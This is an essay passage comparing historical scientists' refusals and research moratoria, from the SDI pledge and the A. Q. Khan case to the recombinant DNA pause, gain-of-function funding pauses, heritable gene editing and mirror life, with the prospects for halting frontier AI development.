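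In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. The SDI office began recruiting university scientists in spring 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. In June, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright started a petition at Cornell. Physics Today reported at the time that the petition argued the program depended crucially on individual scientists taking part. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text published by the American Physical Society (APS).

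This was by far the largest of these refusals. By May 1986, about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57 percent of professors in the top 20 physics departments, according to a 1986 item reprinted by the optics magazine OPN.

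The program could do without most of the signers. Physics Today found that 53 of 73 physics professors at the University of Illinois had signed by September 1985, but that between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty were interested in SDI contracts. An SDI official replied to the petition that very little of the program's work was basic research. Industrial and national laboratories would do much of the rest, and their staff could not easily sign. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so signing might have meant promising to resign. Opponents at these laboratories wrote to Congress instead.

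The pledge targeted the program's reputation as well as its labor supply. According to Science for the People, James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's university research, said in 1986 that the office was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that research by someone at MIT would help. By refusing the money, professors also refused to let the office use their names. This is an advantage of a public pledge over quietly deciding not to apply.

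Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but budget deficits, arms control and doubts about the technology all contributed, so it is impossible to say how much the pledge did. The program had still spent about $30 billion by 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed its office and concentrated on shorter-range missiles. Reagan's promised shield became an expanded research program instead of a working weapon, according to *Discursive Choices*. The main obstacle was that nobody, including the people who had pledged, knew how to build a reliable shield.

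### The seizure of German scientists

Governments were competing for scientists while some scientists were trying to withhold their labor. In April 1945 an American mission called Alsos captured the leading German nuclear scientists, and the Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, a house in England. Six of the ten later signed the Göttingen declaration.

After the war, the United States brought in about 1,600 German specialists under the Paperclip program. The Soviet Union took more than 2,000 from its zone of Germany, most of them in one operation in October 1946, when soldiers woke the specialists early in the morning and put them on trains with their families. Each side wanted the Germans' skills and wanted to keep the other from getting them.

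German rocket engineers helped both the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Wernher von Braun's team built missiles for the US Army and later led the development of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Soviet officials had another German group help reproduce the V-2, Germany's wartime missile, but kept the group apart from Soviet designers and sent its members home in the 1950s. These captured experts helped Soviet engineers catch up, but the engineers didn't need them to launch the first satellite in 1957.

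Soviet teams also found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, reportedly thought this saved about a year on the first reactor for making plutonium.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets had taken prisoner, carried knowledge both into and out of the Soviet Union. While there, he helped develop a centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium needed for bombs from ordinary uranium. After the Soviets released him in 1956, he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. His design spread through Western Europe, where A. Q. Khan later came across newer versions of it.

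### Paying former Soviet scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of weapons scientists had tiny salaries that often arrived months late. Western governments feared that some would work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. In late 1992, Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists and their relatives at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea.

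The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, often with Western partners, and the member governments decided which to fund. The center made tax-free payments directly to participants so that their institutes could not keep the money.

Over about two decades it spent more than $800 million on projects involving more than 70,000 people, or roughly $11,000 a person, including equipment. The imaginary buyout of AI researchers discussed earlier would pay each of them $3 million a year. Western governments could afford to pay so many Soviet scientists because the scientists earned so little and their own employers were not bidding to keep them.

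Scientists could receive the payments without leaving weapons work. Most participants kept their old jobs and worked on the projects part time, and US auditors noted in 2001 that the State Department did not monitor what they did the rest of the time. The program was meant to keep scientists from going to work for new employers, so it could succeed even if they continued to design weapons for Russia. A program to slow AI would also have to stop researchers from working for their current employers.

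To test whether such payments worked, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, in a survey published in 2005, whether they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. About 20 percent said they would. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing, even after Ball and Gerber allowed for other differences between them.

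That is good evidence that the payments worked, but not proof. Scientists who won Western grants may already have had more Western contacts and less interest in going elsewhere. The survey also measured what scientists said they would consider, not what they would do with a real offer. Some who said they would consider moving might never have moved, and some who said they wouldn't may have hidden their plans.

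Very few weapons scientists are known to have gone to work on other countries' weapons, but a small number can be enough, so a program that pays scientists to stay home can fail at its main purpose even if 99 percent of them stay. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with an explosives system that could be used in a bomb. A member country had told the agency that this person had spent much of their career in another state's nuclear weapons program.

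Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the center, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. By then Russia could pay its own scientists again and no longer wanted foreigners so close to its weapons institutes.

### A. Q. Khan and the limits of one insider

The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how much damage one mobile insider can do. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium for power stations. Khan had only limited clearance, but his employer asked him to help translate secret centrifuge documents and let him into a plant he should not have entered. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers, which was perhaps just as useful.

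Pakistan put Khan in charge of an enrichment laboratory the next year. European companies sold him many of the parts, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than their components. Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978 and could make enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s. Without him, it would probably have taken much longer.

Khan then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His customers' results varied greatly. Libya bought thousands of components and received a bomb design, but it never operated more than a few test machines before giving up the program in 2003. Iran bought centrifuge drawings in 1987 and took about two decades to start large-scale enrichment, though political pressure caused some of the delay. Pakistan had the same designs, along with Khan, a large team of engineers and a government determined to keep funding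 them despite their mistakes.

The Dutch authorities had suspected Khan before he left. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest him so that it could follow his contacts. If Lubbers was right, the case shows that a government may identify a dangerous insider and still decide that it has more to gain from watching than from acting.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

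Libya's purchase did not give it a working plant, so drawings alone were not enough. In their work on tacit knowledge, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar argument about bomb design. The weapons designers they interviewed described years of apprenticeship. The designers' computer programs only approximated an explosion, so they had to learn from past tests which results to trust. A newcomer could not acquire that judgment by reading the program.

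They also cite the spread of the bomb as evidence. Los Alamos took a little over two years from its opening to the first test. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but still took four years to test a bomb after making it a top priority. Britain had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos and took nearly six. If explicit instructions were enough, copying the bomb should have been much faster than inventing it.

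This history is part of their argument that a long halt could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. A test ban would start the process, because new designers could no longer check their judgment against real explosions.

The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in some of its warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, officials found that they had kept few records and that nearly everyone who knew the process had left. Relearning it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the renewal of the warheads by at least a year. The engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which nobody had known was important.

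But they did succeed within a few years, which is the strongest argument against the idea of uninvention. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that reinvention would be easier than invention, since everyone would know that the bomb works and could use better computers. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much that would help by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. However, they did not have to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge concerns manufacturing.

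The difficulty of producing bomb material also helps explain why the bomb spread slowly. The Soviet and British projects spent much of their time building reactors and plants to produce plutonium, so they could not have tested a bomb much earlier even if they had understood the design better. For a country with enough highly enriched uranium, the simplest kind of bomb is also far easier to design than the plutonium bombs those countries tested first. South Africa built six of these simpler bombs without a full nuclear test. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier for a government that already has the material and will accept a crude weapon.

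### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most weapons scientists had only one possible customer, their own government. They therefore knew whom to petition, but the government could easily ignore them, and anyone who refused to work was opposing the state, sometimes in wartime. AI researchers mostly work for private companies that also need customers, investors and political goodwill. They can ask a government to restrain their employer, which Szilard could not do. But when the state is the customer, AI researchers are in much the same position as the physicists, as Google's employees discovered after their success with Project Maven.

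Secrecy made joint action hardest where the work was most advanced. Manhattan Project scientists risked prosecution if they discussed their work with outsiders, and many could not discuss it even with colleagues. The large public refusals, in Göttingen and over SDI, came from people outside secret programs. Researchers at frontier AI companies can compare opinions much more freely, and more than a thousand did so publicly in July 2026. That freedom could shrink if governments began to classify frontier research.

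A government that wants to limit nuclear weapons can control uranium and plutonium as well as people. Khan was dangerous mainly because he knew how to produce these scarce materials. Advanced chips have a similar role in AI, but they are commercial products with many harmless uses. Better methods also weaken chip controls by reducing the number of chips needed, whereas physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can use. Over time, controlling chips is therefore likely to be a weaker substitute for controlling people than controlling nuclear material has been.

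A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 could not legally take the work to a competitor, so his departure slightly reduced the labor supply for the bomb. The United States didn't have a second laboratory for designing nuclear weapons until 1952, when it opened Livermore partly because Teller was dissatisfied with Los Alamos. A frontier AI researcher who resigns can join a rival, so refusal by staff at only one company has less effect in AI than it had in weapons science.

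The physicists who refused usually had good work to go to. Rotblat turned to medicine, Feynman stayed in university physics, and the professors who turned down SDI money could apply for other grants. They gave up little of the science they cared about, which probably helps explain why thousands were willing to sign the SDI pledge. Universities can't offer AI researchers nearly as much computing power or pay as a frontier company can. But many of those researchers have far more savings than a physicist had in 1945, and can afford to stop working altogether.

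Fear of a rival brought Rotblat to Los Alamos and Bethe back to the hydrogen bomb. It affects AI researchers in the same way, and many say they would slow down only if others did. Rotblat left once he was convinced that there was no German bomb to race against. Today's researchers would need similarly convincing evidence that other companies and countries had stopped.

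## What moratoria in genetic engineering achieved

Biologists have persuaded a whole field to stop a line of research, which no weapons scientist managed to do. Their first moratorium, in 1974, held for seven months and ended with rules that most of them accepted. Later attempts went less smoothly, partly because money, secrecy and national borders mattered more, as they do in frontier AI.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

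Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Bacteria could then make vast numbers of copies of a frog gene, and might one day make human insulin. The bacterium they usually used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain that escaped might spread among people.

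One laboratory stopped voluntarily before there was a moratorium. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, alarmed her instructor at a summer course by saying she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*. Berg recalled in a 2008 essay that his group deferred the work until it could be sure there was no risk. This delayed Mertz's research but did not hold back the field. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned a frog gene with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Doogab Yi (2025), describes as an experiment that safety concerns had kept Mertz from doing.

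In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposing that scientists throughout the world defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They advised caution about cloning animal genes but did not ask anyone to stop. They conceded that nobody had demonstrated a risk and that science would lose some worthwhile experiments. The signers included Cohen and Boyer, who were as well placed as anyone to do the work.

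About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California the following February, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. Most agreed that the research should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) called for stronger containment where the estimated risk was greater. It defined four levels, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. Riskier work also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

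In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published guidelines along these lines. They were stricter than the pause in some ways. Cloning the human insulin gene, for example, now required a laboratory of the highest containment level, known as P4.

### Why the pause held

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium on recombinant DNA research was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it despite many protests. Berg and Singer (1995) also say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied. They are not neutral, because they helped organize the Asilomar conference, but no violation has come to light since.

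Nobody had the legal power to enforce the pause, but a scientist who ignored it would have had a lot to lose. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and they relied on each other for materials. Cohen sent out his plasmid on condition that the recipients not use it for the experiments that worried him. NIH paid for much of the American work, and in Britain the Medical Research Council told its own laboratories to stop. Biologists also got credit by publishing, and a paper on a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to reviewers who had stopped their own experiments.

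Scientists also gave up little by complying. The pause covered two kinds of experiment, so most laboratories had plenty of other work. The letter had asked for a conference early the next year, so scientists could expect a decision within months. No company was yet selling products made with the technique.

These conditions were all present at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The next few years help separate them because only some of them changed. The laboratories were still few and still depended on public money and journals, but the rules no longer had an end date and the work had obvious commercial value. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and several teams raced to clone the insulin gene.

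Compliance got worse. In early 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin DNA with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that the team discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". A rival group under Walter Gilbert at Harvard ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain.

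Genentech found a lawful way around the NIH guidelines, which were meant to address the risk from unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. Its partners built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which the restrictions did not cover, and bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. The guidelines didn't stop the race, but they led the winner to use a method that avoided the feared hazard. They had modest success in changing how the technology developed, but none in slowing it.

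The hazard turned out to be small. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. So although the episode is good evidence that scientists can pause their research, it can't show that pausing prevents a disaster.

### The charge that scientists kept control of the question

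Some critics think the scientists defined the problem narrowly to keep control of it. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but when he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, they did not invite him. He later sat beside Berg on public television and called recombinant DNA an "invitation for abuse", according to the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*.

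Berg and Singer reply that the choice was deliberate, because time was short and such uses were still speculative. But Berg also had a political motive. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 comparison of Asilomar with the debate over gene editing, quotes him admitting that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. In the end, Congress passed no restrictive law.

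The narrow agenda also left out money. In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, crediting Cohen and Boyer as inventors but not Mertz or Morrow. Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter, but this broke no promise because the signers had agreed only to defer certain experiments. Cohen said that he would not profit personally and that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines. The patents eventually earned Cohen's and Boyer's universities about $255 million.

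I think the critics are right about the motive but underrate what the narrow agenda achieved. A conference that had tried to settle questions about eugenics, weapons and patents in three and a half days would probably have agreed on nothing. The drawback was that NIH's guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, just as private money was entering the field.

### The funding pause on dangerous viruses

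In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. This was a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The government could enforce this because it paid for the research, including some of the work of the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier. It could not enforce it on work that other governments or private donors funded.

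The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. The rest lost up to three years, which can be most of a doctorate or a postdoctoral contract. Nobody has a good count of similar experiments abroad, so it is hard to say how much work moved there. NIH also decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was helping to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics have argued ever since that it should have.

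The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review before funding. By early 2019 it had cleared Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume their experiments, although the review had not settled whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy. He also ended federal funding for such research in countries such as China. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to cover privately funded work, which critics had complained the 1976 guidelines left out.

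### Heritable gene editing

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and precise after 2012. An edit to an embryo affects nearly every cell of the future child, who can pass it on. In 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other scientists urged their colleagues not to try such edits in patients. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed without broad public agreement and better evidence of safety, but gave nobody the authority to decide when those conditions had been met.

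In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and none of them warned the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally.

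Colleagues who disapproved refused to publish He Jiankui's results, but he had already done the experiment in private. Only a state could punish him, and it did so after the children were born. The punishment may still have deterred others, since no one else is known to have produced a gene-edited baby.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a moratorium on heritable editing of perhaps five years, after which each country would decide for itself. Researchers who observed it gave up little, because they could still edit embryos in the laboratory and treat patients by editing cells that don't pass on the change. By 2020, at least 70 countries prohibited heritable editing, and Congress had barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it.

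Private investors are now testing this moratorium too. In 2025 the press reported that Preventive, a San Francisco startup, had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will not try to create a baby unless research shows the method is safe. Also in 2025, three organizations of gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

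### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed or right-handed shape, and living things nearly always use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite versions. Immune systems and natural predators recognize microbes largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed.

Until recently governments funded work toward such cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, that hoped to build them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2024, 38 researchers from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some signers had long hoped to make them (JCVI, *Researchers call for global discussion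 about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"*, 2024), and some had received the 2019 money (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* why they gave up their own mirror-cell work. They had wanted to make cells that resisted contamination and drugs that the body would not break down. But chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and Adamala and Glass could keep building normal synthetic cells. They lost a long-term ambition but kept their jobs, their methods and most of their research program.

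The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington doubts the danger of mirror bacteria. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that they would compete badly with natural bacteria, and he is unconvinced by a warning raised so early.

Funders come closest to enforcing limits on mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have refused to support attempts to create it, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But as of February no major scientific body had declared one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Intermediate steps are harder to agree on. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. Fady would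 prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

By July 2026 no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), so there is no sign that the work has moved elsewhere. That is encouraging, but the restraint has not been tested much, because mirror life was still 10 to 30 years away by the estimate Glickstein (2026) gave in November in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. Building it will get cheaper, and in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass can imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror cells are safely contained.

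*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prevention has to work the first time, because containment may be impossible once a mirror organism exists. It calls for the United States to commit to never making one, even if the country suspects a rival of trying, and to work openly with China instead of forming a bloc against it. A pledge to stop only if others do would be weaker. An unconditional commitment is easier to defend for mirror life than for AI, because a country that made mirror bacteria first would gain little it could safely use.

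### How frontier AI compares

Of the conditions that help a moratorium work, frontier AI best meets that of having few laboratories. Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, and a newcomer needs a huge supply of chips, whereas the tools of gene cloning soon spread to thousands of laboratories. Chipmakers and cloud providers could also supply only customers who accept certain conditions, as Cohen did with his plasmid. But Cohen was giving the plasmid away, while a chip company would be turning down its best customers and would probably do so only if a government required it.

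No funder has the power over frontier AI that NIH had over biology in 1974. Private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for most of the work. Governments would have to act through law, export controls or their own contracts. The genetic cases suggest that governments should not rely on grant conditions, since the 1976 guidelines and the 2014 funding pause did not cover private laboratories.

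Journals also have little influence over AI companies, which don't need to submit papers. A biologist had to publish an important result to get credit for it, but an AI company can use an unpublished training method in its next model and profit from it for months. Peers have more influence, because researchers care what colleagues at other companies think of them and may want to work there later. But peers can't object to work they don't know about, and even in academic biology, the people who knew of He Jiankui's plans kept quiet.

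AI differs most from the biology of 1974 in its commercial value. The scientists at Asilomar wrote that their technique had no practical application yet. Frontier AI companies already earn billions of dollars from their models, and many of their researchers own valuable shares. The insulin race is therefore a better guide to AI than the pause that came before it. It suggests that well-paid, competitive researchers would look for exceptions within months and some would ignore the rules.

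Even a short halt would be expensive for frontier AI companies. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months, but the biologists who joined it did not risk losing a market, and they could run other experiments in the same field in the meantime. If the AI companies least likely to join a halt are only two to five months behind the leaders, as estimated earlier, a seven-month pause would let them overtake the leaders. A frontier company could move its researchers to safety or to products during a halt, but its future income depends mainly on more capable models.

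The biologists had a way to resume their experiments within a year, because they could rank experiments by risk and test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. AI companies could agree on some comparable conditions for resuming, such as an outside audit and monitoring of every AI agent. But there is no accepted test for whether a much more capable model is safe, and evidence about this year's models may not apply to next year's. Without such a test, a halt could end as the gain-of-function pause did, with a review process in place but the original disagreement unresolved.

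Violations of a halt on AI development would be easier to detect in one respect, because a large data center is much easier to find than a scientist editing an embryo in an ordinary fertility clinic. But a halt also needs inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Although states rather than scientists made that treaty, it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

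The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that mirror life should be easier to stop than nuclear weapons were because nobody has made it yet and it offers little benefit. Neither is true of frontier AI as a whole. A moratorium could have a narrower target, such as AI systems that design their successors without human supervision, which do not exist yet, judging by Anthropic's index of its own research. But companies expect such systems to put them far ahead of their rivals, so the second reason does not apply. The moratorium would have to start soon, while researchers could still comply by not building these systems rather than by shutting down ones that already worked.
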